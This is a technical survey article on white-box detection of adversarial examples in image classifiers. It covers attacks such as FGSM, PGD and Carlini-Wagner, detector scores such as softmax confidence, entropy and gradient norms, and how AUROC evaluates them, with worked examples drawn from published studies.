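# White-box detection of adversarial examples: softmax confidence, gradient norms, Monte Carlo dropout and hidden activations

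## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Adversarial examples are best known in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Some defences try to make the classifier label altered inputs correctly. Detectors try to identify these inputs without changing the classifier's output, so that the system can reject them. A white-box detector uses values from inside the classifier: the confidence of its output, the size of its gradients, the spread of its outputs when random units are dropped, or the activations of its hidden layers.

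When Carlini and Wagner (2017) surveyed the field in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, researchers had begun trying to detect adversarial examples because no published defence could reliably classify them correctly.

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Given the added pattern on its own, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

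To put this more exactly, a classifier turns an input x into one raw score per class, the logits Z(x). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The classifier returns the class with the largest of these numbers, and that number is its softmax confidence. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the difference between two logits determines the ratio between their probabilities, and a lead of 5 makes one class about 148 times as probable as the other. An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but that the classifier labels differently. The attacker chooses the wrong label in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one.

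Researchers mostly measure how close x′ is to x using one of three norms of the change x′ − x, and this article calls the result the distortion. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.01, the L-infinity distortion is 0.01 and the L2 distortion is about 0.55. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

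Most of the measurements come from four collections of images:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): small colour photographs of the digits on house fronts.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 images set aside for validation.

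Detection results on MNIST often don't hold on other datasets. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner traced one apparent signature of adversarial examples to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero in natural images but have small positive values after typical attacks. A statistical test that picked up this difference worked on MNIST but found no difference on CIFAR-10.

### The basic attacks

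The simplest illustration of why tiny changes can be enough is a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No value changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 values, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Counterexamples have since weakened that explanation, as Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) note in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, but the attack derived from it still works.

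That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and y is the true class. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM changes every pixel by ε in that direction, in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, FGSM made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

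Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the size of one step and clip pulls every pixel value back to within ε of the original. On ImageNet the repeated steps produced finer changes than FGSM, which at large ε destroyed the content of the picture.

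An attacker can stop BIM as soon as the label flips or let it continue, and Feinman and colleagues tested both versions. On CIFAR-10 the mean L2 distortion was 0.48 when the attack stopped at the flip and 2.14 when it continued. The stopping point also affects detection, because an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label switches, gets nearly equal scores for two classes, and further steps widen the gap.

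Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, has nearly the same formula:

x₀ = x + random noise within ±ε,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest point in the permitted region around x. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as a difference from BIM's clipping, but the two operations coincide under the L-infinity norm, so the real difference is the random start. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient alone would do much better. They had experimental evidence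 but no proof, and they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. PGD has nonetheless become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM, which takes a single step, underestimates how badly a network can fail.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) minimises the distortion plus a penalty that shrinks as the logit of the attacker's chosen class rises relative to the highest other logit. The penalty stops shrinking once the chosen class leads by κ, the attack's confidence setting. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, and a larger κ gives a more confident misclassification but requires more distortion.

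### What a detector adds

A plain classifier assigns one of its labels to every input, even when none of them fits. A detector adds a score s(x) and a threshold τ. If s(x) exceeds τ, the system flags the input and either rejects it or sends it to a person. The score can be any quantity that tends to be higher for adversarial inputs. If a quantity tends to be lower for them, as softmax confidence might be, the detector uses its negative. The operator chooses τ, and a lower τ catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs.

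Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, describe detection as a check that comes before the classifier. For a white-box detector that order cannot hold strictly, since the classifier has to process the input before there is anything to measure. The access it needs varies with the signal:

| Signal | What the detector needs from the classifier |
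|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The logits or the softmax output from one ordinary run |
| Hidden activations | The values of one or more intermediate layers from the same run, and often training data for comparison |
| Gradient norm | The weights, and a backward pass through the network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout, and many runs with it switched on |

Dropout switches off random units during training and normally stops when training ends. Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training and passed every image through the network 50 times. A model's operator can do this, but an outside customer who receives only a label cannot compute any of the white-box signals.

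In the literature on attacks, a white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data. This article uses "white-box" only for detectors. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish the attacker's knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. Knowledge of the detector matters more when judging a detector.

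A blind attack tries to fool only the classifier. The attacker may still know every weight of the classifier, and in most published tests does. In a detector-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner subdivide detector-aware attackers by whether they have the trained detector or know only its type and how it was trained. They treat the blind test as a minimum that any detector ought to pass easily. Passing it does not show that a detector will withstand a detector-aware attack, because an attacker who knows how the detector's score is computed can search for inputs that keep it low.

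### The off-manifold hypothesis

Most white-box detectors rely on an assumption about where adversarial examples lie. A 28-by-28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost all points in that space look like static. Natural images occupy a thin region that researchers picture as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Moving along this surface can turn one plausible image into another, such as a 3 into an 8.

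Feinman and colleagues reason that the change has not moved the attacked image along the surface into another class, because a person still sees the original object in it. Since the classifier's label has changed anyway, they infer that the attack pushed the image off the surface, to a place where the training data did little to constrain the network's behaviour.

The inference is plausible, but networks also misclassify natural images, which lie on the surface by definition. The CIFAR-10 network in the same paper misclassified 17.4% of the unaltered test images. An attack might in principle cause the same kind of error with an image that is still on the surface.

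If the attacked image has left the surface, Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where it can end up.

1. It may lie far from the data of the class that the network now predicts. A measure of distance from the training data should then expose it.
2. It may lie near that class's data but far from the decision boundary, for instance in a pocket that the data surround without filling. Distance is small here and the classifier's answer is firm, which makes this the hard case for any detector.
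3. It may lie near both the data and the boundary. Distance again gives little away, but small disturbances of the network can flip the label, and a measure of uncertainty may register that.

If the hypothesis is right, attacked images should sit in emptier regions than their originals. Feinman and colleagues estimated the density of the predicted class's training images around an input in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered this density for 92.4% of the images. Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison with the L2 version and found that the attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases.

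The size of the change may explain much of the conflict, although the two experiments used different networks and are not cleanly comparable. The mean L2 distortion was 2.70 in the experiment that supports the hypothesis, while the L2 attack on Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded with only about 0.17. Perhaps only large changes move an input out of the region of natural data, or perhaps the smallest changes do too, but in a way that does not show up in the last hidden layer. In either case, "off the manifold" poorly describes adversarial examples as a class.

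### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%.

Suppose that a detector scores five inputs. Two are adversarial, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are clean, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold gives these rates:

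| Threshold | Adversarial inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 67% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. In the example, the curve has height 1/2 for false positive rates from 0 to 1/3, and height 1 after that. The area is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

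Counting pairs gives the same number. Two adversarial and three clean inputs make six pairs. The adversarial input with a score of 0.9 outscores all three clean ones, and the one with 0.4 outscores two of them, so the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six pairs. AUROC is thus the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score helps distinguish the two classes but tends to be higher for clean inputs.

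AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including those nobody would use. In the example, no threshold catches both attacks without also rejecting a clean input, which the AUROC of 0.83 does not show. Reporting a detection rate with its false positive rate is therefore often more informative. Carlini and Wagner tested networks trained on adversarial examples to recognise them, and on CIFAR-10 they found a detection rate of 70% with a false positive rate of 40%, a result they considered enough on its own to count as a failure.

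The figures also depend on which images are in each group. Feinman and colleagues included images with random noise in the clean group, as well as untouched ones. This makes the test stricter, because a detector that merely responds to any disturbance will do badly. Their adversarial group included some failed attacks: the CIFAR-10 network still classified 7% of the FGSM images correctly, so these were not strictly adversarial examples. Neither the two rates nor AUROC depends on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where attacks are rare.

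## Softmax confidence

Softmax confidence is the signal that takes the least computation, because the classifier already produces it. The softmax turns the logits Z(x) into probabilities F(x), and the detector flags x if the largest probability, maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, is below a threshold t. The operator can choose t using only clean images. If 5% of them have a confidence below t, the false positive rate is 5%. The detector needs no training and no second run of the network.

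Detection by softmax confidence rests on the idea that training pushes confidence towards 1 on training images but not on other kinds of input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this on ordinary mistakes and unrelated inputs, and left attacks to a separate paper. Confidence separated wrong from right predictions with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of landscapes and rooms with an AUROC of 0.95.

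The absolute confidence values were much less informative. Mean confidence was 80% on the CIFAR-10 network's wrong predictions and 91% on random noise given to the MNIST network. The AUROC for detecting noise was still 0.90, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. A useful threshold may therefore have to be close to 1, and it has to be set from data, because a confidence of 91% can't be read as a 91% chance of being right.

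Unlike mistakes and noise, adversarial examples come from an attacker's search, which usually uses the gradient to make the wrong class more probable, so the model's confidence need not fall. In the panda example, GoogLeNet was far more confident about the altered image than about the original. A detector that flags low confidence, with a threshold anywhere between those two values, would flag the clean image and pass the attack.

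### Other scores from the same logits

The maximum is only one number out of the whole output, and researchers have tried several others. Entropy,

H(x) = −Σᵢ F(x)ᵢ log F(x)ᵢ

also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The first is what a network produces when it hesitates between two classes, and the second shows a more general doubt.

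The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution measures how far the output is from giving every class the same probability. With K classes it equals log K − H(x), where H(x) is the entropy of the output, so it ranks inputs in the exact reverse order of entropy. In their baseline tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that its results were close to those of the maximum softmax probability.

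The energy score is −log Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ). It depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 100. Detectors that use the score flag inputs with high energy, because no class has a large logit for those inputs.

The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither the margin nor the softmax output, but the margin does not level off near 1 as the softmax confidence does. If the margin is m and there are K classes, the confidence is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ) and at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of zero means the confidence is 50% or less, and with ten classes, a margin of 10 means it is above 99.9%.

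Suppose that a classifier with three classes gives a clean image the logits (8, 1, 0), and that one attack stops as soon as the second class overtakes the first, while another goes on:

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Energy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (8, 1, 0) | 0.9988 | 0.010 | −8.0 | 7 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | (3.0, 3.1, 0) | 0.51 | 0.786 | −3.8 | 0.1 |
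| Attack that goes on | (1, 9, 0) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | −9.0 | 8 |

In the second row, the exponentials are 20.1, 22.2 and 1, so the confidence is 22.2/43.3, or 0.51. A threshold of 0.9 flags this image. In the third row, the exponentials are 2.7, 8,103 and 1, so the confidence is 8,103/8,107, or 0.9995, and the image passes. Its confidence is slightly higher than the clean image's. The other scores also rate it as more normal than the clean image, so they do no better. Changing the formula cannot help when the attacked logits look like those of an ordinary, confidently classified image.

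### The cost of a typical output

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out that an attack that stops when the wrong class reaches about 50% softmax confidence is often easy to detect, because clean images usually get higher confidence. They based this on what was known about clean images and did not report a detection rate.

They then measured how much harder an attack becomes if the softmax output has to look typical. For correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the softmax output's KL divergence from the uniform distribution. A detector-aware iterative attack then had 1,000 steps to find a misclassified image whose divergence lay within a set distance of that mean.

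| Permitted distance from the clean mean | Mean L2 distortion | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 83% |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 1.08 | 63% |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 2.82 | 70% |

The distortion rose by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 distortion of 0.43 would change each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, and a distortion of 2.82 would change it by about 13. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker can evade the detector only with a more conspicuous image.

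Neither column of the table changes steadily as the limit tightens, perhaps because the averages cover different sets of successful attacks. The limit applied on both sides of the mean, whereas a detector that flags only low confidence would let an unusually confident image through. An attack also gives only an upper bound on the distortion needed to evade detection, because a better search might find smaller changes.

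Even so, between 63% and 83% of the constrained attacks succeeded. Hendrycks and Gimpel conceded that attackers could already bypass the softmax detector. They argued that it makes attacks harder, and suggested combining it with other detectors to make them harder still.

### What the softmax discards

If an attack continues after the label has flipped, it may leave traces in the logits that are not visible in the probabilities. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) studied two such cases with ImageNet classifiers in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*.

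In the first, they kept raising the logit of the wrong class long after the confidence had reached 1. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a value close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With two classes and ordinary 32-bit numbers, this happens at a margin of about 17, and from then on the probability no longer registers any increase. (The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the confidence in the class used to compute it approaches 1, which matters for the detectors in the next section.)

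Their example began with a photograph of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised with 99% confidence. They made three altered versions, and the network labelled each one "radio" with 100% confidence. The top logits for the three versions were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No unaltered image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. An upper limit on the logits would have caught all three altered images, although their softmax outputs were identical.

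In the second case, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together. Once these two were far above the rest, the confidence depended only on the difference between them, and it stayed at about 0.6 while both logits kept growing. They measured the strength of these images by how often those made to fool VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50. This transfer rate kept rising although the confidence hardly changed, so an attack that looks weak by its softmax output can be strong by another measure.

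The second case is less troubling than the first for a detector that flags low confidence, because an image at 0.6 would probably fall below the threshold. Ozbulak and colleagues proposed the logits as a first line of defence, which seems reasonable for a filter that takes little compute. But the logits reached extreme values because the optimisation ran for so long and the pixels only had to form a valid image. An attacker doesn't need such extreme values. The 9 in the three-logit example is ordinary, and an upper limit on the logits would not catch it.

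### CLIP becomes more certain under attack

Most of these tests used networks trained for one fixed list of classes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, whose users supply the classes as short sentences, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The model turns the image and each sentence into vectors, and the logit for a class is the cosine similarity of the two vectors divided by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a similarity difference of only 0.05 becomes a logit margin of 5, which makes one class far more probable than the other.

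Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, mean accuracy fell from 64% to 4%. Entropy also fell on most of the datasets under all three attacks, which means that CLIP became more certain even though it was wrong more often.

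These blind attacks targeted the label, not the entropy. On datasets where average entropy fell, a detector that flags high entropy would tend to flag the clean images, although the average alone does not determine the AUROC. The effect is not limited to CLIP. Entropy also scored below chance on photographs of cats and dogs, in experiments described in the section on Monte Carlo dropout.

One likely reason is that CLIP often has low confidence on clean images. For example, its clean accuracy was only 20% on a dataset of aircraft models, where many classes look alike. If the probability is initially spread over many classes, an attack that raises one logit will concentrate it. An attack can do this much less to a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence on clean images is already close to 1. The same entropy threshold could therefore work on one classifier and fail on another, even against the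 same attack.

### Training for usable confidence

These results all come from networks that were not trained to be uncertain about attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) argued in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that networks can learn this uncertainty through training.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give attacked images their original labels. It works against changes up to the size used in training, but often fails against larger ones. In slides on the method, Stutz and colleagues described a network trained on SVHN with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, which was robust to changes within that limit but failed at larger ones.

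Their own method instead trains the network to lower its confidence as an attacked image moves away from the original. At test time the system rejects low-confidence inputs, so it doesn't have to label every attacked image correctly. They hope the network will continue to become less confident at distances beyond those used in training. Training a network only to keep the label constant doesn't teach it a trend that could continue beyond that range.

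Stutz and colleagues trained a network only on L-infinity attacks. They reported better robustness to larger L-infinity changes and to L2 and L0 attacks, none of which were used in training. Accuracy on clean images was also higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

Their tests included detector-aware attacks designed to maximise confidence. For each type of change, they ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier and cleared the confidence threshold. This is stronger evidence for confidence as a signal than any blind test, but it applies only to classifiers trained in this way, so adding a threshold to an existing network does not give the same protection.

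Lu and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP by further training. They converted each similarity into a positive number αₖ, the evidence for class k:

αₖ = exp((cosine similarityₖ + 1) / 0.07)

These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Their proportions give the class probabilities, and their sum measures the total evidence. The logarithm of that sum is the negative of the energy score of the rescaled logits, so the method keeps the quantity that the softmax discards. Training then penalised differences between the Dirichlet distributions of clean and attacked images.

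This raised mean accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 4% to 31%, while clean accuracy fell from 64% to 54%. Matching only the softmax outputs gave 29% under attack and 45% on clean images, so keeping the total evidence mainly helped on clean images. The retrained model also no longer showed the general fall in entropy under attack. However, the approach makes the outputs for attacked images resemble those for clean ones, which helps the model label attacked images correctly but makes them harder to detect.

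### What the 2026 AUROCs separate

In *selective classification*, a system may decline to answer when it is too uncertain. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared seven forms of adversarial training in this setting. They reported an AUROC of 0.97 under AutoAttack and 0.86 on clean images for networks with ordinary adversarial training and Cutout, which masks part of each training image.

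The first figure is the probability that a random wrong prediction is more uncertain than a random right one, with both taken from the same test condition. Under AutoAttack, the right predictions are those on which the attack failed. The high figure therefore does not show how well uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones, and it gives no false positive rate for ordinary clean images, many of which AutoAttack could have made the model misclassify.

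It also depends heavily on the attack. The main measure that Sournac and colleagues used is called AUGRC. It is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate, so lower is better. It can also be written as a probability about two random inputs: that the first is misclassified and the second is more uncertain than the first. If a is the accuracy and e = 1 − a the error rate, this gives

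AUGRC = a·e·(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

where the first term covers pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, and the second covers pairs of wrong ones. With the reported accuracy of 52.1% and AUROC of 0.97 under AutoAttack, the formula gives the published AUGRC of 12.2%.

Under PGD with 100 steps, the same networks had an AUGRC of 15.5%. PGD generally leaves accuracy at least as high as AutoAttack does. If that held here, the AUROC under PGD was at most about 0.84. PGD therefore made the networks' uncertainty less informative than AutoAttack did, even though it is the weaker attack as measured by accuracy.

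The separation may look better under AutoAttack than under PGD because AutoAttack's public code returns the original image when every attack in the package fails, while PGD always returns an altered image. The correct predictions under AutoAttack would then come from clean images, and from the easiest of them.

Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of attacked images a system could accept while keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted answers. For three strong training methods the share was between 18% and 26%, while a perfect ranking would have allowed more than half. They concluded that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack. That conclusion is too strong. Two of these methods had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93 under the same attack, so the ranking was informative, though not good enough for such a strict limit.

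Their remedy, much like that of Lu and colleagues, trains a classifier from the start to output a Dirichlet distribution and keeps it stable under attack. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it improved accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% and AUGRC from 7.9% to 6.5%, averaged over clean and AutoAttack conditions. Its AUROC, which measures the ranking alone, was lower than the baseline's under three of the four ways of augmenting the training images. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes rather than from recognising them better.

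## Gradient norms

A network learns by computing the gradient of its loss, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusting the weights in the opposite direction. A gradient-norm detector computes this gradient for an incoming image after training, but uses the gradient's size as a score instead of updating the weights. The size is usually the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) or the L2 norm.

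Detectors use two gradients. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value and measures how quickly the loss changes as the image changes. The FGSM and PGD attacks use this gradient. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry for each weight and measures how strongly a training step on this image would change the weights. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, while the weight gradient may have millions.

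The input gradient and the weight gradient should both be large on adversarial examples, but for different reasons. Near a decision boundary, a small change in the image can change the output a lot, so an adversarial example that lies there should have a large input gradient. Training pushes the loss on the training images towards zero, which also shrinks their weight gradients, so an image that the network fits badly should have a larger weight gradient.

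### A substitute for the true label

During training, the loss compares the output with the true label. A detector doesn't have that label at run time, so it has to differentiate something else. Three substitutes are common:

- The predicted label. The loss is then J = −log c, where c is the softmax confidence.
- A uniform target, which gives each of the K classes the probability 1/K.
- The model's output itself. The detector differentiates the class outputs directly and needs no loss.

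A confident misclassification would have a large loss, and usually a large gradient, if the loss were computed with the true label. When the predicted label is used instead, the loss only measures how far the network's probability for that label is below 1, so it is close to zero if an attack produces a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Confidence times activation size

In the last layer, the gradient norm for the predicted label has a simple formula. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, so that the logits are Z = Wh + b. The loss is

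J = −log c = −(logit of the predicted class) + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

With the predicted class as the label, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit Zₖ is Fₖ − 1 for the predicted class and Fₖ for every other class, where Fₖ is the softmax probability of class k. If the predicted class has probability c, its entry in the gradient is −(1 − c). The other entries are positive and add up to 1 − c, so the absolute values of all the entries add up to 2(1 − c).

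The weight Wₖⱼ multiplies the activation hⱼ and contributes only to Zₖ. Its gradient is therefore the gradient at Zₖ times hⱼ, and the absolute values over the whole weight matrix add up to

‖∂J/∂W‖₁ = 2(1 − c) · ‖h‖₁

Suppose the activation norm ‖h‖₁ is 20. In the three-logit example from the previous section, the attack that stops at the boundary has a confidence of 0.513, which gives a gradient norm of about 19.5. The clean image has a confidence of 0.9988 and a norm of about 0.05. The attack that continues past the boundary reaches a confidence of 0.9995 and a norm of about 0.02. A detector that flags large gradients therefore catches the first attack but misses the second.

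Besides confidence, this score depends only on the size of the activations. If that size were the same for every image, the score would rank images exactly as confidence does and have the same AUROC. In the example, the confident attack's gradient norm would match the clean image's only if its activations were about 2.7 times as large.

Gradients further back in the network contain more information. By the chain rule, they multiply the same vector at the logits by the derivatives of the logits with respect to earlier weights or pixels. With two classes, the input gradient is

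∇ₓJ = (1 − c) · ∇ₓ(other logit − predicted logit)

The second factor measures how steeply the margin between the classes changes with the image, which the confidence does not measure. But the first factor still shrinks the product towards zero as the confidence approaches 1.

In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) measured how often an attacked image has a larger weight-gradient norm than its original, using MNIST and two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes. Besides the attacks already described, they used JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one at a time, and DeepFool, which moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary until the predicted label changes.

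| Attack | Norm rose, MNIST | Norm rose, two CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 98% | 93% |
| BIM, continued | 64% | 2% |
| JSMA | 99% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% |

On the CIFAR-10 images, continuing BIM after the flip reduced the share from 93% to 2%. Dhaliwal and Shintre explain that most attacks leave the image near the boundary, where the loss is sensitive to the weights, while the longer attack pushes it into a less sensitive region. The formula predicts this for a confident wrong answer. FGSM's low figure probably has the same cause. Its single large step had a mean L2 distortion of 5.43, the largest of the six, and may have moved many images well past the boundary.

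### GradNorm's opposite sign

In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), Huang, Geng and Li proposed GradNorm, a detector that treats a large gradient as a sign of a normal image. They built it to detect out-of-distribution inputs, images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and did not test it on adversarial examples.

GradNorm's loss is the KL divergence between a uniform target and the softmax output. At the logits, its gradient is Fₖ − 1/K, which is zero when the network gives every class the same probability. The last-layer norm becomes

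‖h‖₁ · Σₖ |Fₖ − 1/K|

With the predicted label, the gradient measures the distance from complete certainty, and with a uniform target it measures the distance from complete indecision. Ordinary images mostly get confident predictions, so they have small gradients in the first case and large ones in the second. The three-logit example, again with an activation norm of 20, shows the reversal:

| Input | Confidence | Norm with the predicted label | Norm with a uniform target |
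|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.9988 | 0.05 | 26.62 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 0.513 | 19.49 | 12.41 |
| Attack that goes on | 0.9995 | 0.02 | 26.65 |

The change of target doesn't help with the confident attack, whose score again looks slightly more normal than the clean image's.

The uniform target has an advantage for detecting unfamiliar images. Huang and colleagues found that ImageNet images tended to produce larger activations and more confident outputs than images from other sources. Both factors raise a familiar image's score when the target is uniform. If the target is the predicted label instead, high confidence lowers the score, which partly cancels the effect of the large activations.

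GradNorm was tested on an ImageNet classifier with images of plants, scenes and textures from outside its classes. The activation factor alone had an average AUROC of 0.75, the output factor 0.82 and their product 0.86. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 55% of the others, against 71% for the energy score. When the predicted label was the target, the ImageNet images had smaller gradients than the others, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

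Huang and colleagues also found that the gradient norm of the last layer alone worked better than that of all the weights together, which had an AUROC of 0.81. Using only the last layer means GradNorm takes little compute. It may not need a gradient at all, since the last-layer norm can be calculated from h and F, which an ordinary run of the network already produces.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, examined that question. They introduced a score of their own, ExGrad, which computes the gradient norm for every possible label and averages these norms using the model's own probabilities as weights. The formula derived above holds for any label k if Fₖ replaces c, so the last-layer version is

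Σₖ Fₖ · 2(1 − Fₖ) · ‖h‖₁ = 2‖h‖₁ · Σₖ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)

They then compared seven gradient scores with simpler ones that need no backward pass. Each of the six tests used one of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and another as the unfamiliar data. ExGrad was the best gradient score, with an average AUROC of 0.926, but the output factors of ExGrad and GradNorm, without gradients or activations, scored 0.933 and 0.935.

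On ImageNet the activations did help. GradNorm reached 0.864, and the product of the activation norm and the energy score (with its sign reversed, so that high values indicate familiar inputs) reached 0.879. ExGrad fell to 0.694. Igoe and colleagues couldn't explain this drop but suspected the much larger number of classes. Part of the reason may be that ExGrad, like the norm for the predicted label, multiplies two factors that move in opposite directions.

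Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that the size of the gradient shows how much the network would have to relearn to represent an unfamiliar image. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. A score they designed to bring out this difference had an AUROC of 0.787 with the whole network and 0.925 with the last layer alone. They concluded that everything the earlier methods got from gradients was available more easily by other means.

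This conclusion also applies to adversarial examples for the last layer, because the algebra holds for any input. The evidence for the earlier layers comes only from experiments with unfamiliar images. An attack slightly changes an image of a familiar object, which may affect the derivatives in those layers differently than a photograph of something new does.

### A threshold on the input gradient

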